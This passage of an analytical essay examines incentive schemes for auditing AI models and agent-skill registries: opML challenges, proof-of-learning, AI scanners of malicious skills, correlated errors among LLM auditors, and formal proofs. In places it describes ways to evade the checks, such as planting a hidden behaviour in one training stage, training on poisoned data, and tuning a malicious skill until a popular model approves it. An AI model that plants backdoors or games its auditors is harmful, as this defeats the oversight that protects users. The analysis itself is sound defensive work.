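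The alternative, opML, works like an optimistic rollup. The developer, here the party that runs the model, posts an answer and a stake, and the answer stands unless an auditor challenges it in time. If an auditor does, the two compare their results halfway through the calculation, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. About 30 rounds can narrow a billion steps to one, which the blockchain itself runs. opML fixes the random seeds and avoids ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round differently on different hardware, so that honest computers get exactly the same results.

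One honest auditor is enough to stop a false answer. Conway and colleagues calculate that if ten auditors each have a 50% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one isn't is 99.9%. But auditors who aren't malicious may still be lazy, and if each of them checks only half the time, the chance that at least one checks a given answer is about 94%.

To see how often a rational auditor would check, suppose the developer stakes *D* and gains *G* from undetected cheating. The auditor earns *R* for a successful challenge and loses *L* if a false answer stands. Running the model costs either party *c*. Each pair of payoffs lists the developer's first.

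| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cheats** | −*D*, *R* − *c* | *G*, −*L* |
| **Developer is honest** | −*c*, −*c* | −*c*, 0 |

This is the inspection game again, except that a cheating developer also saves the cost of the work. If the developer cheats with probability *m*, checking earns the auditor *mR* − *c* on average and not checking earns −*mL*. These are equal when

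*m* = *c* / (*R* + *L*).

If the auditor checks with probability *q*, cheating earns the developer −*qD* + (1 − *q*)*G* and honesty earns −*c*. These are equal when

*q* = (*G* + *c*) / (*G* + *D*).

The paper's theorem gives the second denominator as *R* + *D*, but the proof yields *G* + *D*. Suppose *c* is $0.001, the paper's estimate for 1,000 tokens from a model like GPT-3.5, *D* and *G* are $1 each, and *R* and *L* are $0.50 each. The developer then cheats on one answer in 1,000 and the auditor checks half of all answers, so about one answer in 2,000 is false and undetected. With the misprinted denominator, the auditor would check two-thirds of all answers.

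Conway and colleagues try to remove the remaining cheating with an "attention challenge". It resembles the messages that Mamageishvili and Felten have validators post, but each auditor combines the model's answer with their public address instead of a secret key. If an auditor has to respond with probability *P* and loses *S* for failing to respond, checking is always better when *PS* is greater than the cost of checking, *c*. A rational developer then never cheats. Zhao and colleagues say opML leaves a constant rate of cheating, which is true of the basic game but not of the version with the attention challenge.

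In the paper's example, *P* is 0.1% and *S* is $1, so *PS* equals the $0.001 cost of checking. An auditor who expects no cheating is indifferent between checking and not checking, so the penalty would have to be slightly larger to make checking worthwhile. Locking up the deposit and paying transaction fees adds $0.002 per request, twice the cost of running the model. The auditors also need a fee, since they pay for every check and find nothing when developers are honest. Because the addresses are public, one auditor could run the model and pass the answer to the others.

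### Did anyone train it?

Training a model takes far more computation than running it once, so auditors can realistically repeat only a sample of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, the developer divides the training into stages and publishes a fingerprint of the model after each one. The auditors then choose stages at random, obtain the model from before and after each chosen stage, and repeat the training in between. The rules prescribe the random seed for every stage, so repeating honest training should give the same result.

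The developer also trains some stages with one of two alternative seeds. These are the harmless flags of the capture-the-flag mechanism. An auditor who can't reproduce a stage with the normal seed tries one of the alternatives. The researchers tested the scheme on small image-recognition models with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training stages | 1,000 |
| Auditors | 5, all checking the same stages |
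| Stages with a flag | 20% |
| Stages checked | between 1 and 50 |
| Developer's reward | twice the cost of training |
| Penalty for a developer caught cheating | loss of the reward only |

Checking 50 stages took each of the five auditors only 6.1% as long as the training itself, but their combined time was about 31% of the training time.

A developer can claim that a faked stage was a flag. Auditors who find that the normal seed doesn't work will then guess between the two types, and a majority of them will back the claim about half the time. Even so, if 50 stages are checked, a developer who skips a tenth of the work would get away with it only about 7% of the time. On average, the developer would lose three-quarters of the training cost instead of making a profit equal to that cost.

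The scheme deters developers who want to save money on computing, but it is less effective against sabotage. Suppose a developer corrupts just one stage, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour. The auditors have a 5% chance of choosing that stage and a 50% chance of exposing the corruption if they do, so it goes unnoticed 97.5% of the time. The scheme's designers acknowledge that stopping a developer who profits from a wrong model requires other defences, such as anomaly detection. None of the checks would catch a developer who trained faithfully on poisoned data.

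An auditor earns a reward for reporting the same flag as the majority, loses twice that amount for a mismatch, and earns nothing for correctly reporting a normal stage. If repeating one stage costs 1 unit and 20% of stages are flagged, the reward must be more than 11 units. At about that level, an honest auditor earns 2.2 units per stage and spends about 1.2, while a lazy auditor who always reports "normal" loses 4.4 units per stage.

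These figures assume that the other auditors are honest. If all five auditors reported the first type of flag every time, each would earn 11 stage costs per stage for no work. The payment rule doesn't prevent this, though the registry would probably notice because every honest developer would fail. Auditors could also collude with the developer. If one of the five did, the chance of exposing a faked stage would fall from 1/2 to 5/16. If two did, it would fall to 1/8, and the auditors would have to check four times as many stages to compensate.

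*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) handles disagreements differently. It puts a random flag in each stage, which the developer later reveals. If an auditor's report doesn't match the revealed flag, other auditors repeat the stage using that flag. Auditors then have less to gain from agreeing on an invented flag, although a developer could still leak the real ones.

Zhao and colleagues calculated their payment table for capture-the-flag peer prediction in the same setting. Each auditor checks only half of the training stages and so notices a flag only half the time. Zhao and colleagues say even that is far more checking than necessary.

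### How good are AI tools as auditors?

A registry can't check a verdict on a skill by repeating a single calculation, so one that uses AI auditors depends on their accuracy. Shen and colleagues tested six scanning methods on 1,079 skills, of which they had labelled 779 malicious and 300 benign. Some methods look for suspicious patterns or permissions, while others have a language model read the skill. The best single tool, SkillScan, was 96.0% accurate. It missed 5.7% of the malicious skills and rejected none of the benign ones. Accuracy rose to 97.6% when all six methods voted with equal weight and a skill needed at least four "safe" votes for approval.

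Whether that is an improvement depends on how common malicious skills are. They made up 72% of the test set but only about 1% of ClawHub's April snapshot. At the test's error rates, the six tools together would catch about 26 more of the snapshot's 627 malicious skills than SkillScan alone, but would wrongly reject about 3,000 benign ones. SkillScan's record on benign skills is also less certain than it looks, because a tool that wrongly rejected 1% of them would still have about a 5% chance of accepting 300 in a row.

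Shen and colleagues then removed one tool at a time and let the other five vote.

| Tool removed | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| SkillScan | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| Static | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Manifest | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| LLM | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Repello SkillCheck | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Security Scanner | 2.2% | 3.6% |

They conclude that every tool contributes. But it takes three "unsafe" votes to reject a skill whether five or six tools vote, so removing a tool can only increase the number of malicious skills missed, however poor the tool is. (The 0.1% figures also can't be simple counts, since one skill in 300 is 0.33%.)

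The table reveals more about which tools fail together. Removing either Static or Manifest eliminates nearly all the wrongful rejections, so both must have voted "unsafe" in nearly every one. The third vote came from Repello SkillCheck about four times in five and otherwise from Security Scanner. The increases in misses imply that about 7% of the malicious skills were rejected by exactly three votes. An attacker could have got any of those skills approved by fooling one more of the tools that voted against it.

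Adding more tools doesn't always help. When Shen and colleagues added a seventh tool of average quality to their model, wrongful rejections rose from 4.5% to 15.4%, because three "unsafe" votes were still enough for a rejection and one more tool could cast one.

The labels may favour the tools. Shen and colleagues used automated scanners to find candidates for the test set, and some of the tools they tested are also scanners. People made the final decisions using a written rubric, but malicious skills that no scanner flagged may never have become candidates. Shen and colleagues warn that the labels are not fully independent of the methods and that the results don't estimate how accurate a deployed committee would be.

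### Why five similar auditors are not five votes

If five auditors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If all five run the same model with the same instructions, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority is right little more than 90% of the time.

Between these extremes, a useful approximation for the number of independent votes that *n* auditors are worth is

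*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two auditors' errors. At *ρ* = 0.5, five auditors are worth about 1.7. If that correlation arises because half the time they all share one judgement and half the time they judge independently, their majority is wrong 5.4% of the time, about six times as often as with full independence.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even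 when they shared neither. Most of the tasks were not about security, so the right value of *ρ* for malicious skills is unknown.

Attackers make auditors' errors more correlated. If an attacker revises a malicious skill until a popular model approves it, the attacker has fooled every auditor who uses that model.

### Whose stake is at risk?

A program has no money of its own, so any slash falls on the person or company that runs it. That operator can respond by buying a better tool or leaving the registry, but the threat doesn't make the program read more carefully.

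AI tools make inspection much cheaper. By Shen and colleagues' figures, running SkillScan on an average skill costs about 18 cents, or 0.9% of a $20 monthly subscription. If the reward is $50, the slash is $100 and the tool performs as it did in the test, inspection is profitable whenever more than about 0.13% of submissions are malicious. The malicious share in the April snapshot would therefore give an operator good reason to run the tool, provided the other auditors vote truthfully.

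But SIGIL pays the same for a correct vote whatever method produced it, and it counts a vote as correct if it matches the consensus verdict. If four auditors use one popular tool and the fifth uses a better one, the fifth is slashed every time it catches something the others miss, unless a re-audit later reverses the verdict, which is unlikely if the new panel uses the popular tool too. The safest tool for an operator is therefore the one most other operators use. Consensus payments thus push AI auditors toward shared errors, which make their votes less valuable.

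A registry could reduce this problem by assigning different tools to different seats, or by testing operators with planted flaws. It would also have to identify who operates each auditor, because AI lowers the cost of Sybil identities as well as inspections. One person can run 50 copies of a program for little more than the computing bill.

### When an AI system writes the code

Who owns the deposit also matters when the developer is an AI system. Whoever posted the deposit loses money if it is forfeited, so that person has a reason to supervise the system, but the penalty may not change what the system does. If penalties don't influence the system, a registry should treat its malicious share as fixed and choose an inspection rate for that share.

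*TrustChain-Review* (Naserameri, 2026) models the review of code written with AI assistance as a game between a developer, a reviewer and a platform. The developer can verify the code thoroughly or submit it with little testing, the reviewer can read it carefully or superficially, and the platform can use basic review or a stronger form that records evidence of what the reviewer did.

Careful review pays for the reviewer when the extra reward, the extra reputation and the reduction in expected penalties add up to at least the cost of the extra effort. The platform makes a similar comparison. Let *r* be the probability that a change is harmful, *L* the loss if nobody notices, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the chances that harm escapes basic and strong review. If strong review costs *K* more and brings other benefits worth *A*, it is worthwhile when

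*r* ≥ (*K* − *A*) / (*L*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)).

Suppose a missed fault costs $10,000, basic review misses half the faults, and strong review misses a fifth. If strong review costs $60 more per change and has no other benefits, the platform should use it for changes with at least a 2% chance of being harmful.

These conditions don't amount to an equilibrium, as Naserameri acknowledges, because the model doesn't specify payoffs for every combination of choices. This omission hides the verifier's dilemma. The model treats the expected penalty for superficial review as fixed, but that penalty would shrink toward zero if every developer submitted good code, because a superficial reviewer would have no flaws to miss.

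Naserameri tests the idea only by simulation, with 30 runs of 1,000 reviews for each of six systems. The sizes of the code changes come from a dataset of 328,340 real changes, but Naserameri chose the rates of malicious reviews (15%) and superficial reviews (20%), as well as the strength and cost of each system. AI assistance doesn't appear in the data or vary in the simulation. The table shows four of the six systems, with benefits and costs on the simulation's own scale.

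| System | Malicious reviews detected | Superficial reviews detected | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reputation scores | 52% | 53% | 0.120 | 0.252 |
| Fixed rewards and penalties | 66% | 64% | 0.190 | 0.231 |
| Strong review for risky changes | 63% | 61% | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| Strong review for everything | 79% | 73% | 0.328 | 0.152 |

Applying strong review to everything detects the most but has the lowest net benefit of the six systems. Naserameri recommends it for high-risk code and the selective version for routine work. Yet fixed rewards and penalties did better than the selective version on both kinds of detection, on cost and on net benefit. The selective version did better only on the average of each round's benefit-to-cost ratio.

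The selective system also uses the length of a change to estimate its risk, and sends anything longer than about 853 units (presumably characters) to strong review. An attacker could keep a malicious change under that length. The attempted Linux backdoor of 2003, for example, depended on a single missing equals sign.

### Auditors with unequal skills

AI developers also make claims about their systems that users might check for themselves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) studies one such claim, that an algorithm protects the people in its data through differential privacy. The algorithm adds noise so that changing one person's record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^*ε*, which is about 1.1 at *ε* = 0.1 and 2.7 at *ε* = 1. A smaller *ε* means stronger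 privacy but usually less accurate results, so a developer may promise a small *ε* and secretly use a larger one.

The developer moves first, choosing the *ε* that gives the best combination of accuracy and chance of passing the audit. A user then decides how much to learn before judging the claim. Users differ in *λ*, the effort needed to reduce their uncertainty by a given amount, which is low for an expert and high for someone who would have to study the subject first.

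Suppose the evidence points to a violation with 85% probability, the user thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand, and either kind of wrong verdict costs the user 1. By the paper's formula, the user passes the developer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(0.7/*λ*)).

An expert with *λ* = 0.1 passes the developer about once in 1,100 cases. At *λ* = 1 the figure is 33%, and at *λ* = 10 it is 48%, hardly better than tossing a coin. If learning is impossibly expensive, the verdict doesn't depend on the evidence at all, and the developer violates the promise as much as possible. Cheap access to information keeps the developer closer to it. (One remark in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the paper's own conclusion.)

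For a registry, this suggests that giving auditors better documentation and tools could deter developers as well as improve verdicts. But the model has only one auditor at a time, despite the "herd" in the paper's title. It doesn't combine verdicts or let one user rely on another's work. The paper also leaves for future research the question of how to motivate users, who would have little reason to study the algorithm if they could wait for an expert's opinion.

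### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. If a developer supplies a mathematical proof that the code has some property, a small program can check every step. The auditor doesn't need to trust the developer or the AI system that wrote the proof, and there are no voters to bribe. Anyone who doubts the result can run the checker again.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. For a library that supports RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs can't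 crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

In the inspection game, a proof would make each audit take very little work and catch every violation, so a registry could check every submission. But this applies only to properties that someone has written down precisely. It is easy to specify that a program never writes past the end of an array, but hard to specify that it does nothing the user would object to, and much of a skill is ordinary prose, which has no such specification. The presentation editor that uploads its user's files to a stranger could come with a valid proof that the upload never causes a memory error. To catch it, someone would have to specify which servers the skill may contact, and an auditor would have to judge whether that list was reasonable.
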